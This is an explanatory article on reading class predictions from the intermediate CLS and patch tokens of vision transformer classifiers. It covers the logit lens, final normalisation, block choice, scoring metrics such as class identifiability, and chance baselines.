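# Reading class predictions from the intermediate tokens of vision transformer classifiers

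## How a vision transformer classifies an image

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a vector and passes all the vectors together through a stack of similar layers. In an image classifier, a final matrix multiplication, the class head, turns one of those vectors into a score for every class. The class head normally runs only once, at the end. But in most of these networks the vectors have the same length at every layer, so researchers can also apply the class head to vectors from earlier layers and see which classes score highest. These scores, called a readout, help researchers follow how a classifier arrives at its prediction without training anything new.

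The transformer came from natural language processing. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) changed it as little as they could to make it accept images. Their model ViT-B/16 is a convenient example. The B stands for the base size, and the 16 is the side length, in pixels, of the square patches the image is cut into.

### From pixels to 1,000 scores

ViT-B/16 divides a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 square patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 768 numbers in total. A learned matrix maps these numbers to another vector of 768 numbers, the patch token. The two lengths match by coincidence in this model. ViT-L/16, the large version, maps the same 768 pixel values to a vector of 1,024 numbers, and ViT-B/32, whose patches are 32 pixels a side, maps 3,072 pixel values to 768 numbers. The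 relevant length for readouts is the token's, which is the model's width.

A patch token does not yet contain any information about where its square was in the image, so the network adds a position embedding, a learned vector that differs for each place in the sequence. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with five labelled examples per class. Accuracy was about 64% with position embeddings and only slightly lower, about 61%, without them.

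The network also adds one extra vector, the CLS token (short for "class"), to the front of the sequence. Training sets its starting value, which is then the same for every image, so any information it later holds about a particular image must have come from the patch tokens.

All 197 tokens then pass through 12 blocks. After the last block the model takes the CLS token alone and applies the final normalisation, which rescales the vector's entries to mean zero and unit variance and then applies a learned scale and shift. The result goes to the class head, which holds one weight vector of 768 numbers for each of the 1,000 classes. The score, or logit, of class $c$ is a dot product plus a constant:

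$$\text{logit}_c = w_c \cdot \mathrm{LN}_{\text{final}}\!\left(x_{\text{CLS}}^{12}\right) + \beta_c$$

Here $x_{\text{CLS}}^{12}$ is the CLS token after block 12, $w_c$ is the class's weight vector (also called its class embedding), and $\beta_c$ is the constant. The model predicts the class with the highest logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order.

For pretraining on larger datasets, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a small network with a hidden layer as the classification head. They replaced it for fine-tuning with a single linear layer that predicts the final set of classes.

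### Inside a block

Each block consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (a multilayer perceptron, here a small network of two linear layers with a nonlinearity between them). For token $i$ in block $b$:

$$u_i^b = x_i^{b-1} + a_i^b, \qquad a_i^b = \mathrm{Attn}^b\!\left(\mathrm{LN}(x^{b-1})\right)_i$$

$$x_i^b = u_i^b + m_i^b, \qquad m_i^b = \mathrm{MLP}^b\!\left(\mathrm{LN}(u_i^b)\right)$$

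The vector $x_i^{b-1}$ is the token as it enters the block, and $u_i^b$ is its state between the two layers. Each layer computes an update, $a_i^b$ or $m_i^b$, which the block adds to the token's current vector. The LN inside each block is the same kind of layer normalisation as the final one, with its own learned scale and shift.

The attention layer takes all 197 tokens at once, written $x^{b-1}$ without an index, so that every token can receive information from every other. From each token it computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines, after a softmax over all the tokens, how much of the second token's value the first one receives. ViT-B does this in parallel in 12 attention heads of 64 dimensions each, which are unrelated to the class head. It then joins the 12 results for each token and maps them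 back to 768 numbers.

The MLP layer processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies the nonlinearity and reduces the result back to 768, using the same weights for all 197 tokens. If an MLP update moves the CLS token towards "zebra", the layer computed that update from information already in the CLS token.

Attention also changes what a patch token represents. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each attention head reaches. Even in the lowest layers, some heads span most of the image, while others reach only nearby patches. In the second half of the network, most heads reach widely. A patch token therefore starts as a description of one square but soon includes information from other parts of the image. Each token keeps its place in the grid, so one can draw the tokens' readouts as a map over the image, but the score at a given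 place may depend a lot on pixels elsewhere.

### One running sum, one width

The sum that each token carries from layer to layer has a name from research on language models, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. In their description it is a communication channel: a layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, and what it has added stays there unless a later layer removes it. For ViT-B the whole history of a token fits on one line:

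$$x_i^{12} = x_i^0 + \sum_{b=1}^{12} \left(a_i^b + m_i^b\right)$$

That is the input embedding plus 24 updates, 12 from attention and 12 from MLP layers.

The width never changes because each layer's output is added to its input, and vectors must have the same length to be added. A layer can use other widths internally (64 dimensions in an attention head, 3,072 in an MLP), but its output must have 768. The class head takes 768 numbers because its input comes from the end of this same stream. A single image produces 25 × 197 = 4,925 vectors that the class head could accept, counting the input and the state after each of the 24 layers, but it ordinarily receives only one of them.

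This makes a readout possible, but not necessarily meaningful. The class head would also return 1,000 numbers for a random vector, and some class would always rank highest. The ranking is meaningful only if the network encodes class information in its intermediate tokens in the same form that the class head later uses, which the architecture does not guarantee.

### The logit lens

The idea of trying it anyway comes from language models. In August 2020, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT*. GPT-2 predicts the next word or word fragment of a text, and its largest version has 48 blocks and a width of 1,600. It ends by multiplying each position's final vector by a matrix, which gives a score for each of 50,257 text fragments. nostalgebraist applied the same matrix to the vectors between the blocks and called this method the logit lens. The early layers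 often gave nonsense and the middle layers gave plausible guesses, which then converged on the model's final answer, often well before the last block. The lens tracks what the model is about to output, which can differ from the actual text. After the words "model with 175", for instance, an intermediate guess was "million" and the model later settled on a comma, while the actual text continued with "billion".

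nostalgebraist pointed out that applying the output matrix to intermediate tokens could work in one model and fail in another with exactly the same outputs. It would fail if each layer first rotated the vector it received in a different, arbitrary way. Later layers could undo the rotations, so no information would be lost, but the output matrix could not decode the vectors in between. (Rotating the entire stream once, together with every matrix that touches it, is harmless because the output matrix rotates too.) nostalgebraist gave two reasons why trained transformers tend to avoid this problem. Each layer only adds to its input, which leaves the coordinates unchanged by default, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both reasons also apply to image models built from the same blocks, but they describe a tendency of training and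 don't prove that a particular model avoids the problem.

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied the method systematically to image classifiers. They multiplied the CLS token and the patch tokens of every block by the class head's weights, in seven ViT variants, and found that the correct class rises in the ranking as depth increases. Joseph, in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, presented Prisma, a software library that includes patch-by-patch readouts, drawn as a grid of emoji. Joseph also noted that a readout can express only meanings that are among the model's classes, although a yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal".

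The language model GPT-2 learns to predict the next token at every position of a text, so training applies its output matrix to the last-layer vector of every token. In a standard ViT, by contrast, the class head receives only the CLS token from the last block. As Vilas and colleagues observed, this left it unclear whether the class head would give meaningful predictions from patch tokens at any depth.

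In the last block, block 12, the CLS token gathers information from the patch tokens as block 11 left them. Block 12 also updates the patch tokens, but these updates don't affect the logits because neither a later layer nor the class head uses them. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) point out that the training loss therefore has no effect on the final patch tokens of such models. They also found, across dozens of pretrained models, that patch readouts match the image in most classifiers but that nothing guarantees it.

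### Classifiers that end differently

ViT classifiers differ in what they feed to the class head, so this concern applies more to some models than to others.

Most vision transformers classify from the CLS token alone, but some drop it and average the patch tokens of the last block instead. Dosovitskiy and colleagues first got very poor results with averaging, then traced the whole gap to the learning rate. With a suitable rate, the two designs work about equally well, but they are quite different for readouts. Applying a linear head to the average token gives the same result as averaging the head's outputs for the separate tokens (exactly so if the model normalises the tokens before averaging them). Training such a model therefore shapes every final patch token through the class head, although only the average output has to give the right class. One of the seven variants that Vilas and colleagues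 studied averages its patch tokens.

DINOv2 classifiers combine the CLS token with the average of the patch tokens. *DINOv2* (2023), by Oquab and colleagues, presents a family of vision transformers that learn from images without labels. The team then trained a linear classifier on top, leaving the network itself unchanged. They tried the CLS token alone and concatenated with the patch average, used either the last layer or the last four, and reported the best-scoring setting. The ready-made class heads that Schaffer and colleagues examined use the concatenated form. For the base model, this input has 1,536 numbers but a single token has only 768, so anyone who wants a readout from one token has to decide what goes in the other half. These networks also learned to form their tokens before any class head existed, which makes it more surprising when a readout works.

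A fourth design has two heads. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeiT, a ViT that reaches competitive accuracy with ImageNet as its only training data. One version adds a distillation token next to the CLS token. Both tokens pass through the same blocks, but the distillation token has its own linear head, which learns to predict the label that an already trained teacher network assigns to the image. At test time the model adds the softmax outputs of the two heads. The cosine similarity between the two tokens rises from 0.06 at the input to 0.93 at the last layer, so they end up similar but not interchangeable. Anyone reading predictions from such a model needs to specify which head they use. DeiT also comes in a version without distillation, with a CLS token and one head, and a downloaded model's name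 does not always show which version it is.

People who inspect one of these classifiers usually want to understand how it handled a particular image or why it made a particular mistake. They want to know at what depth the correct class first comes near the top of the ranking, and whether it stays there. They also want to know whether the class appears first in the CLS token or in the patch tokens, and whether those patches cover the object. Since every token is a sum of updates, they can also ask which attention and MLP layers put the class there.

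## Applying the class head to intermediate tokens and scoring the result

All of these questions require the class head's output for tokens at several depths. Computing it takes one ordinary forward pass and a few extra lines of code. Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether to normalise, which block to read, and how to turn 1,000 logits per token into a number to compare with chance.

### The procedure

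For ViT-B/16 the procedure looks like this in pseudocode, where `tokens` is a table with 197 rows and 768 columns:

```
tokens = embed(image)          # row 0: CLS token, rows 1-196: patch tokens
logits[0] = head(final_norm(tokens))

for b in 1 to 12:
    tokens = block[b](tokens)
    logits[b] = head(final_norm(tokens))

check: logits[12][row 0] equals model(image)
```

The function `embed` covers everything before the first block. `final_norm` and `head` are the model's own trained layers. Both process each row separately, so they accept either one token or all 197. The loop stores the logits and passes the unmodified tokens to the next block, so the model's prediction stays the same.

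The check at the end compares the readout of the CLS token after block 12 with the model's ordinary output. The two should match, and any difference beyond rounding error means the code has left something out, most likely the normalisation.

One image yields 13 × 197 × 1,000 logits, about 2.6 million numbers or 10 megabytes. Computing them adds only about a ninth to the arithmetic of the forward pass, but storing them for many images takes a lot of space. Vilas and colleagues used five images for each of the 919 classes in ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet with outlines drawn around the objects. That makes 4,595 images and about 47 gigabytes of logits. It is usually enough to save, for each token, the top-ranked class and the logit and rank of both the true class and a few randomly chosen classes, which are useful later as a baseline.

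The usual way to record tokens from an existing model is with a hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen part of the network produces an output. The hook belongs on the whole block, because a hook on the MLP inside it would capture only the MLP's update to the residual stream, not the stream itself. In the source code on PyTorch's *vision transformer* page, a block returns `x + y`, where `x` is the stream after the attention layer and `y` is the MLP's output.

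The model library timm can return intermediate tokens through the function `forward_intermediates`. According to PyPI's *PyTorch Image Models* (2026), the package's release page, every timm model has supported it since October 24, 2026. Its default settings are wrong for a readout, which needs `return_prefix_tokens` and `norm` switched on. For the transformer BEiT, the function by default returns the patch tokens as an image grid, without the CLS token and without normalisation, according to EIR's *Image Models*, a documentation page that reproduces timm's descriptions.

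Two research tools automate more of the process. Joseph's library Prisma wraps a model in its HookedViT class, which exposes the intermediate activations, and its Emoji Logit Lens notebook produces the patch readouts. In the notebook's plots, a label such as "9_pre" refers to the stream just before a block, which is the same vector as the previous block's output. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) released the code for their paper under the title *Analyzing Vision Transformers in Class Embedding Space*. Its `extractor.py` script projects the tokens of any of their seven models into class scores.

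The row of the first patch token depends on the model. In a DeiT model with a distillation token, it is row 2. Some DINOv2 models also have register tokens, which are extra learned tokens that do not correspond to any part of the image, and treating them as patches shifts the whole patch map.

### What the final normalisation changes

Published readouts differ in whether they include the final normalisation and the constant $\beta_c$. Vilas and colleagues write the readout as $E \cdot x$, the matrix of class weights times the token, with neither. Schaffer and colleagues always pass patch tokens through the final normalisation if the model has one, and then apply the head. Written out, the normalisation is

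$$\mathrm{LN}_{\text{final}}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + s$$

where $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's 768 entries, $g$ and $s$ are the learned scale and shift, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

The fraction in the middle has length $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$ whatever the token's original length, so doubling a token leaves its readout unchanged. (Implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, which has no practical effect here.) The token's direction still affects the readout, but the formula alters it. Subtracting the mean removes one component of the vector, $g$ stretches some coordinates more than others, and $s$ shifts every token by the same amount.

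Substituting this into the formula for the logit gives

$$\text{logit}_c = \frac{v_c \cdot x}{\sigma(x)} + k_c$$

with $v_c = g \odot w_c - \mu(g \odot w_c)$ and $k_c = w_c \cdot s + \beta_c$. So a normalised readout compares the raw token with $v_c$, whereas $E \cdot x$ compares it with $w_c$. If the entries of $g$ are all similar and $k_c$ varies little between classes, the two versions rank the classes in much the same order. If not, the version without normalisation measures the token in coordinates that the trained head never receives.

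The term $k_c$ doesn't depend on the image, so a token that contains little evidence for any class will get a ranking close to that of the $k_c$ values, whichever image it comes from. This is a likely cause if the same few classes lead the early readouts of many images.

Keeping the constant but dropping the normalisation is the worst combination. Suppose, taking $w_c$ and $v_c$ to be equal for simplicity, that a token's dot products with two classes are 6 and 5, and the constants are 0 and 0.5. Without normalisation, the first class scores higher, at 6 to 5.5. If the token's standard deviation is 4, the normalised scores are 1.5 and 1.75, and the second class scores higher. The result without normalisation depends on the token's length, which can change considerably from block to block in the residual stream. Dropping both the constant and the normalisation at least avoids this problem for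 rankings, since multiplying a token by a positive number changes all its dot products by the same factor.

The notation doesn't make clear which version Vilas and colleagues ran. They write the model's own prediction with the same short formula, $E$ times the CLS token of the last block followed by a softmax, but a standard ViT-B/16 normalises that token first and adds a constant after multiplying by $E$. The formula therefore simplifies the model, and it may also simplify the experiment. It would be safest to run both versions when comparing new numbers with theirs.

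The best reason to include the normalisation is that it gives the readout an exact meaning. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of the chess network Leela, explains that reading an intermediate state through the final normalisation and the output matrix gives the same result as setting the outputs of all later layers to zero. Joseph likewise describes the readout as deleting the layers in between. For the CLS token after block 7, the readout is what the model would output if blocks 8 to 12 added nothing. For a patch token, it is what the model would output if those blocks added nothing and the patch's vector replaced the CLS token's at the end.

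This equivalence holds for pre-norm networks such as standard ViTs, in which each layer normalises a copy of the stream rather than the stream itself. Leela is a post-norm network, which normalises the stream after every addition, so skipping the later layers would also skip normalisations that the output depends on. The Leela study therefore sets the later updates to zero but keeps the later normalisations, without their learned shifts.

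Patch tokens add a further complication, because in a model that classifies from the CLS token alone, training fits $g$ and $s$ only to CLS tokens, and patch tokens may be distributed quite differently. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that the normalisation before each attention layer in ViTs already separates the two kinds of token. The separation grew when the researchers gave CLS and patch tokens separate normalisation weights in every block, which added 0.05% to the parameter count. If a model also has two versions of the final normalisation, a readout that treats a patch like the CLS token should use the CLS version.

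Normalising the length of tokens does not remove everything that goes with length. *Bifocal* (2026), a paper on discarding unneeded image tokens in multimodal language models, finds that the CLS token's attention still follows the original length of patch tokens after normalisation, and attributes this to long tokens tending to share a direction. A patch's alignment with this direction explained about four times as much of the variation in attention scores as its length did. The class head could pick up this direction too, in which case unusually long patch tokens would all get similar readouts whatever they depict.

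### Class heads that take two vectors

With the ready-made DINOv2 heads, Schaffer and colleagues put the patch token they want to read in the place of the CLS token and leave the other half of the input, the average patch token, as it is. If $w_c^{(1)}$ and $w_c^{(2)}$ are the two halves of a class's weight vector and $\bar{p}$ is that average, the score of patch $i$ is

$$\text{logit}_c(i) = w_c^{(1)} \cdot x_i + w_c^{(2)} \cdot \bar{p} + \beta_c$$

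with all tokens normalised. The second term is the same for every patch in the image. It therefore cancels whenever one compares the same class's logit at two places, for example on an elephant and on the sky behind it.

The average patch token's term does not cancel when classes are ranked. The average contains information about the whole image, and if its term scores "elephant" 8 points above every other class, a patch of sky will also rank "elephant" first unless the patch's own term scores another class more than 8 points above "elephant". Top-1 rates from this head can therefore overstate how much class information the patches contain. If the average still comes from the last block when earlier blocks are read, the readout of block 3 also includes information that the network only computed in block 12.

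To check the substitution, Schaffer and colleagues trained a second head for each of eight DINOv2 models, this time on the CLS token alone. With the network frozen, they trained for 10 epochs on ImageNet at each of 13 learning rates and kept the most accurate head. The new heads were 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points less accurate than the official ones. Each model stayed in the same category (aligned, inverted or neither) with either head, and the fraction of images with aligned maps changed by at most 5.1 points.

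This is good evidence that the substitution is safe for comparing places in an image. The test compares the same class's logit on object and background patches, so the contribution of $\bar{p}$ cancels out. It shows that the first half of the official weights, though trained together with the second half, behaves much like weights trained to classify on their own, but it doesn't test class rankings. A CLS-only head is the better choice for top-1 rates, class identifiability, or any block before the last, and training one takes little effort because the network stays fixed.

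### Which block to use for patch tokens

It is worth applying the class head to the CLS token after every block, and doing so after the last block gives the model's actual prediction. If the model's head takes only the CLS token, class predictions read from patch tokens after the last block are questionable.

The patch tokens that leave block 12 have no effect on the loss, whereas those that leave block 11 still reach the CLS token through the last attention layer. The difference shows in the gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if a given number changed slightly. For a patch token $i$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}$:

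$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i^{12}} = 0 \qquad \text{but in general} \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i^{11}} \neq 0$$

The MLP in block 12 processes both the CLS token and the patch tokens, but training optimized only its output for the CLS token.

Schaffer and colleagues therefore read patches from the second-to-last block in such models. In DINOv2 they read them from the last block, because the model's head also uses the patch average. The same reasoning favours the last block in models that classify from averaged patch tokens. These models may normalise after averaging, in which case a readout of one token normalises it with its own mean and standard deviation instead of the average's.

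Patch readouts from the second-to-last block are safer, but the gradient argument doesn't guarantee that they make sense. The loss reaches those patch tokens through block 12's learned key and value matrices. Training therefore rewards tokens that give the CLS token useful information after passing through these matrices, without directly rewarding tokens that already point towards the right class weights.

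Schaffer and colleagues compared both blocks in 17 classifiers. The measure was the percentage of images in which the true class scores higher on object patches than on background patches, on average. These are some of the results:

| Classifier | Second-to-last block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet only | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on a larger dataset | 98.4% | 93.8% |
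| ViT-B/16, AugReg2 weights | 98.4% | 88.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| ViT-Ti/16 (a "tiny" model) | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | 95.1% |
| DeiT-S/16 (a "small" model) | 1.4% | 2.2% |

None of the 17 models changed category between the two blocks, not even DeiT-S/16, whose maps are almost always inverted. The largest shift was the 10.4-point drop with the AugReg2 weights. So the missing gradient matters less than one might expect, at least for this measure. But the measure only records which of two averages is higher, and the ranking of classes within a patch could change a lot without affecting it. Vilas and colleagues took their main patch results from the last block, so a new study needs to report both blocks to be comparable with both papers.

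### Five ways to score a readout

Each token now has one logit per class. Let $C$ be the number of classes, $y$ the true class and $r$ the number of classes with a higher logit than $y$, so that $r = 0$ means the true class comes first. The literature uses five scores:

| Score | Definition | Expected value for random guessing among 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 rate | share of tokens with $r = 0$ | 0.1% |
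| Class identifiability | $1 - r/C$ | about 0.5 |
| True-class logit | $\text{logit}_y$ | no fixed value |
| Softmax probability | $e^{\text{logit}_y} / \sum_c e^{\text{logit}_c}$ | 0.1% |
| Cosine similarity | $w_y \cdot z \,/\, (\lVert w_y \rVert \lVert z \rVert)$, with $z$ the normalised token | 0 for a random direction |

Vilas and colleagues introduced class identifiability for vision transformers, adapting a measure from research on language models. It rises as the true class moves up the ranking, long before that class reaches first place. If 50 of 1,000 classes have higher logits than the true class, identifiability is 1 − 50/1,000 = 0.95, while the token counts as a failure in the top-1 rate. With 1,000 classes, a random ranking gives 0.5005 on average, and the lowest possible value is 0.001.

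A readout can score 0.95 with little ability to tell similar classes apart. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds. A readout that recognised a dog but had no idea of the breed would rank the right breed somewhere in the first 120 places, at $r \approx 60$ on average, and would score 0.94. Most of the scale therefore reflects telling broad categories apart, and identifying the exact breed adds only the last 0.06. The mean also doesn't show how scores vary between tokens. A mean of 0.75 could come from tokens that all rank the true class near place 250, or from a mixture in which half the tokens are exactly right and half are random. It helps to report the top-1 rate and median rank alongside the mean identifiability.

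The number of classes also affects the scores. For CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, $r = 50$ gives an identifiability of only 0.5, and the chance level for top-1 rises to 1%.

The true-class logit is the natural score for a map over an image because it compares the same class at different places. It is also the score that splits into contributions from separate layers if the normalisation's $\sigma$ is held fixed. It is less suited to comparisons across depth, because if all 1,000 logits rise by 3 from one block to the next, the true-class logit rises too but the ranking of the classes does not change. Subtracting the mean logit over all classes removes this effect.

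Softmax probability takes the competing classes into account, but it can make evidence that builds up steadily over several blocks look like a sudden decision. For example, if the other 999 classes all have a logit of 0, a true-class logit of 5 gives a probability of 13%, a logit of 7 gives 52% and a logit of 10 gives 96%. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) applies a softmax to the CLS readout of every layer to get a distribution over classes. It takes the class with the highest logit as the layer's prediction, so the softmax doesn't affect the prediction. Intermediate probabilities are also unreliable measures of confidence, because training fits the softmax only to the final output.

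Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the token and the class weights, so it ignores the constant $\beta_c$ and any advantage a class gets from having a long weight vector. Schaffer and colleagues used it to test whether differences in length could explain the inverted maps of four classifiers. Normalised tokens vary in length because the learned scale and shift come after the division by $\sigma$, but in these four models the average lengths of object and background patches differed by about 7% or less. Switching from logits to cosine similarity changed the fraction of images with aligned maps by at most two percentage points, so the choice of score makes little difference in these models.

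### At least one correct token

Vilas and colleagues also report the percentage of images in which the true class ranks first for at least one patch token in the last block. For ViT-B/32 this was 95.58%, against a classification accuracy of 81.71% on the same dataset. For ViT-B/16 it was 97.45%, against 85.69%. They conclude that even misclassified images keep information about the correct class in some of their patch tokens. The ViT-B/32 figures support this conclusion, because at least 13.87% of all images (95.58 minus 81.71) must be misclassified and still contain a correct patch token. That is about three quarters of the model's errors.

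The score is very generous, however, because a single token is enough. For $N$ independent tokens that each guess at random among $C$ classes, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)^N$$

With 1,000 classes, the chance level is 4.8% for the 49 patches of ViT-B/32 and 17.8% for the 196 patches of ViT-B/16. Part of any gap between the two models' scores could therefore come from the number of patches alone. With 196 patches and only 100 classes, the chance level is 86%, which makes the score nearly useless.

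Real patch tokens are not independent, because they exchange information in every attention layer, and this lowers the chance level. The probability that a random label matches the top class of at least one patch is the number of different top classes in the image divided by 1,000. This is 0.1% if all 196 patches have the same top class and 1.2% if they have 12 different ones among them. The figures of 4.8% and 17.8% are therefore high estimates of chance, and the observed values of over 95% are still far above them.

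The more serious problem is that the comparison with accuracy favors the patches, because the classifier predicts only one class per image while the patches together can predict a dozen. A fairer comparison would allow the classifier the same number of predictions. If an image's patches have 12 different top classes, one would check whether the true class is among the 12 highest logits of the final CLS token.

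### Two baselines

Formulas for chance levels depend on assumptions about the tokens, so measuring a baseline as well is better. Vilas and colleagues compared their models with a randomly initialised, untrained model of the same architecture, which their code produces when the `-pretrained` flag is omitted. All the variants they tested on ImageNet-S had a correct patch token in significantly more images than the untrained model did. An untrained network still mixes information between tokens through attention, so this baseline includes some of the dependence between tokens that the formula leaves out. A single random initialisation can be unusual, and running several shows how much the baseline varies.

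An untrained model can't reveal a bias in the trained head, because its own head has different, arbitrary preferences among classes. Shuffling the labels between images while keeping the trained model's readouts can reveal one. Suppose a tenth of the test images show zebras, and the readout after block 2 ranks "zebra" first for every token of every image. The top-1 rate is then 10%, a hundred times the uniform chance level, and an untrained model would probably score far lower. With shuffled labels the rate is still about 10%, which shows that the original score reflects the bias toward "zebra" and not information about each image.

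If every class has the same number of test images, shuffling labels adds nothing for the top-1 rate or mean identifiability, because their expected values are 0.1% and 0.5005 for any readout. Shuffling is still useful for the "at least one" score, because it accounts for the actual variety of top classes, and for logits and cosine similarities, which have no fixed chance level. All tokens of an image should receive the same shuffled label, because they share the true label. For the same reason, significance tests should count images, not tokens. The 4,595 ImageNet-S images contain about 225,000 patch tokens in ViT-B/32, and treating them as separate observations would make almost any difference look significant.

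A stricter version shuffles labels only within a broad category, so that an image of a border collie gets the label of another dog breed. If identifiability stays at 0.94 under this shuffle, the readout shows that the image contains a dog but not which breed.

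## Finding the depth at which the CLS token reveals the class

One can see how a classifier arrives at its prediction by scoring the CLS token's readout after every block and plotting the average scores over many images against depth. Before block 1, the CLS token is the same for every image, so the class head always ranks the 1,000 classes in the same order. On a test set with equally many images per class, both scores are therefore exactly at chance (0.1% for the top-1 rate, 0.5005 for mean identifiability). After the last block, the top-1 rate equals the model's accuracy. A different value at either end suggests a mistake in the code.

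Some libraries number blocks from 0 and others from 1, so curves from different sources can differ by one block because of numbering alone. Models also differ in depth, so Vilas and colleagues rescaled the horizontal axis to put 12-block and 24-block models on the same plot.

The choice of score matters much more. Halfway through the network, the same CLS token can look almost useless when measured by top-1 rate and almost finished when measured by class identifiability.

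### Top-1 accuracy rises late

The earliest of these curves came from work on adversarial examples, images with small changes that make a classifier fail. In *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) wanted to attack a model's predictions at every block at once, so they first checked whether the earlier blocks produced usable predictions. They used three DeiT models, with 5, 22 and 86 million parameters, all trained without distillation. They passed each block's CLS token through the final normalisation and the class head, without further training, and measured top-1 accuracy on the ImageNet validation set.

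In all three models, accuracy was almost zero for blocks 1 to 6 and then rose in the later blocks, several of which did well. Naseer and colleagues concluded that the first six blocks contain no useful information for telling classes apart. As an alternative explanation, they suggested that earlier CLS tokens may hold class information in a form the class head can't use, because training adjusts the network only through the last CLS token.

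These explanations have quite different implications, and top-1 accuracy can't distinguish between them. It can't even rule out that the class head detects a good deal of class information in those blocks, because a true class ranked 20th counts as a failure. "Almost zero" is also imprecise, because 1% accuracy is ten times the chance level but hard to see on a plot scaled to include the last block's accuracy.

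### Identifiability rises early

Vilas and colleagues plotted identifiability for seven vision transformer variants that differ in patch size, depth and training data. Mean identifiability rose over the blocks in all seven, for both CLS and patch tokens. Two of the variants provide weaker evidence about ordinary CLS tokens. One classifies from averaged patch tokens, so its class head was never trained on a CLS token. The other has an extra module, from Naseer and colleagues, designed to align intermediate tokens with the class head.

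CLS tokens' scores also varied less than patch tokens' scores, so the mean curve describes a typical CLS token better than a typical patch. A CLS token that contains no information about the image would rank the classes the same way for every image. The true class could then be anywhere in that ranking, so the scores would be spread evenly from 0.001 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29. The spread has to shrink as the mean approaches 1.

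*Lab Note*, a blog post from January 2026, reports both scores for the same model, a ViT-B/16 pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset. At layer 5, the class head's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet validation images was around 10%, about an eighth of its final value of around 80%. Identifiability at that layer was about 95%, which is about nine tenths of the way from chance to a perfect score.

These numbers are compatible because the two scores set very different tests. Apart from a difference of at most 0.001, identifiability is the share of the other 999 classes that the true class outscores. It is therefore the probability of beating one randomly chosen rival, whereas top-1 accuracy is the probability of beating all 999. If the true class beat each rival independently with probability $p$, it would rank first with probability $p^{999}$:

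| Chance of beating each rival | Average number of classes above the true class | Chance of ranking first |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | practically zero |
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Under this assumption, nearly all of the rise in top-1 accuracy happens as identifiability goes from 0.99 to 1, so the identifiability curve looks flat there.

Whether one class outranks the true class isn't independent of whether others do. In a clear photograph of a zebra, "zebra" probably ranks above every other class, while in a confusing photograph many classes rank above it at once. This is why the ViT-B/16 in *Lab Note* already gets 10% of images right at an identifiability of 0.95, rather than almost none. At that depth, an average of 50 classes rank above the true one, or about 56 among the 90% of images that the readout gets wrong.

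The post's author infers that the true class is frequently among the top 5%. The mean alone guarantees only that at least half of the images have fewer than 100 classes above the true one, since the average would exceed 50 if more than half had 100 or more. The true class is still probably in the top 5% for most images, because a few very bad ranks can pull up an average like this one, but a median rank would show whether it is.

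So the correct class enters the top few percent well before it ranks first, at least in this ViT-B/16. The same may well be true in the first half of DeiT, but Naseer and colleagues didn't measure ranks there. The two models also differ in top-1 accuracy at similar depths (10% against almost zero), possibly because DeiT was trained only on ImageNet.

Low class-head scores also don't show that the CLS token lacks class information. In *Lab Note*, linear probes trained separately for each layer were substantially more accurate than the class head, which suggests that how the CLS token encodes the class changes with depth.

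Anyone reporting the depth at which the CLS token reveals the class therefore has to state the criterion used. Top-1 accuracy is the right score for finding where a model reaches its answer. Identifiability and median rank are better for finding where class evidence starts to build up. The top-5 and top-10 rates are a useful compromise because they show the true class rising through the top few ranks, where identifiability barely changes.

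### Comparing models by the first correct layer

Unlike an average curve, the first layer at which the correct class ranks first shows when the prediction for an individual image first becomes correct. Recording this layer gives one number per image and makes it easy to compare two models.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* used this measure to study how a ViT-B/16 changes when it learns to handle damaged images. The researchers applied Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise, each at three strengths, to 10,000 ImageNet images, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of the six resulting datasets. They tested the copies on 1,000 new images.

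Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. The share of images with the correct class among the model's top ten predictions rose less, from 90.3% to 95.4%. The original model already ranked the correct class in its top ten for nearly three quarters of the blurred images it misclassified, so for those images fine-tuning only had to move the correct class up a few places.

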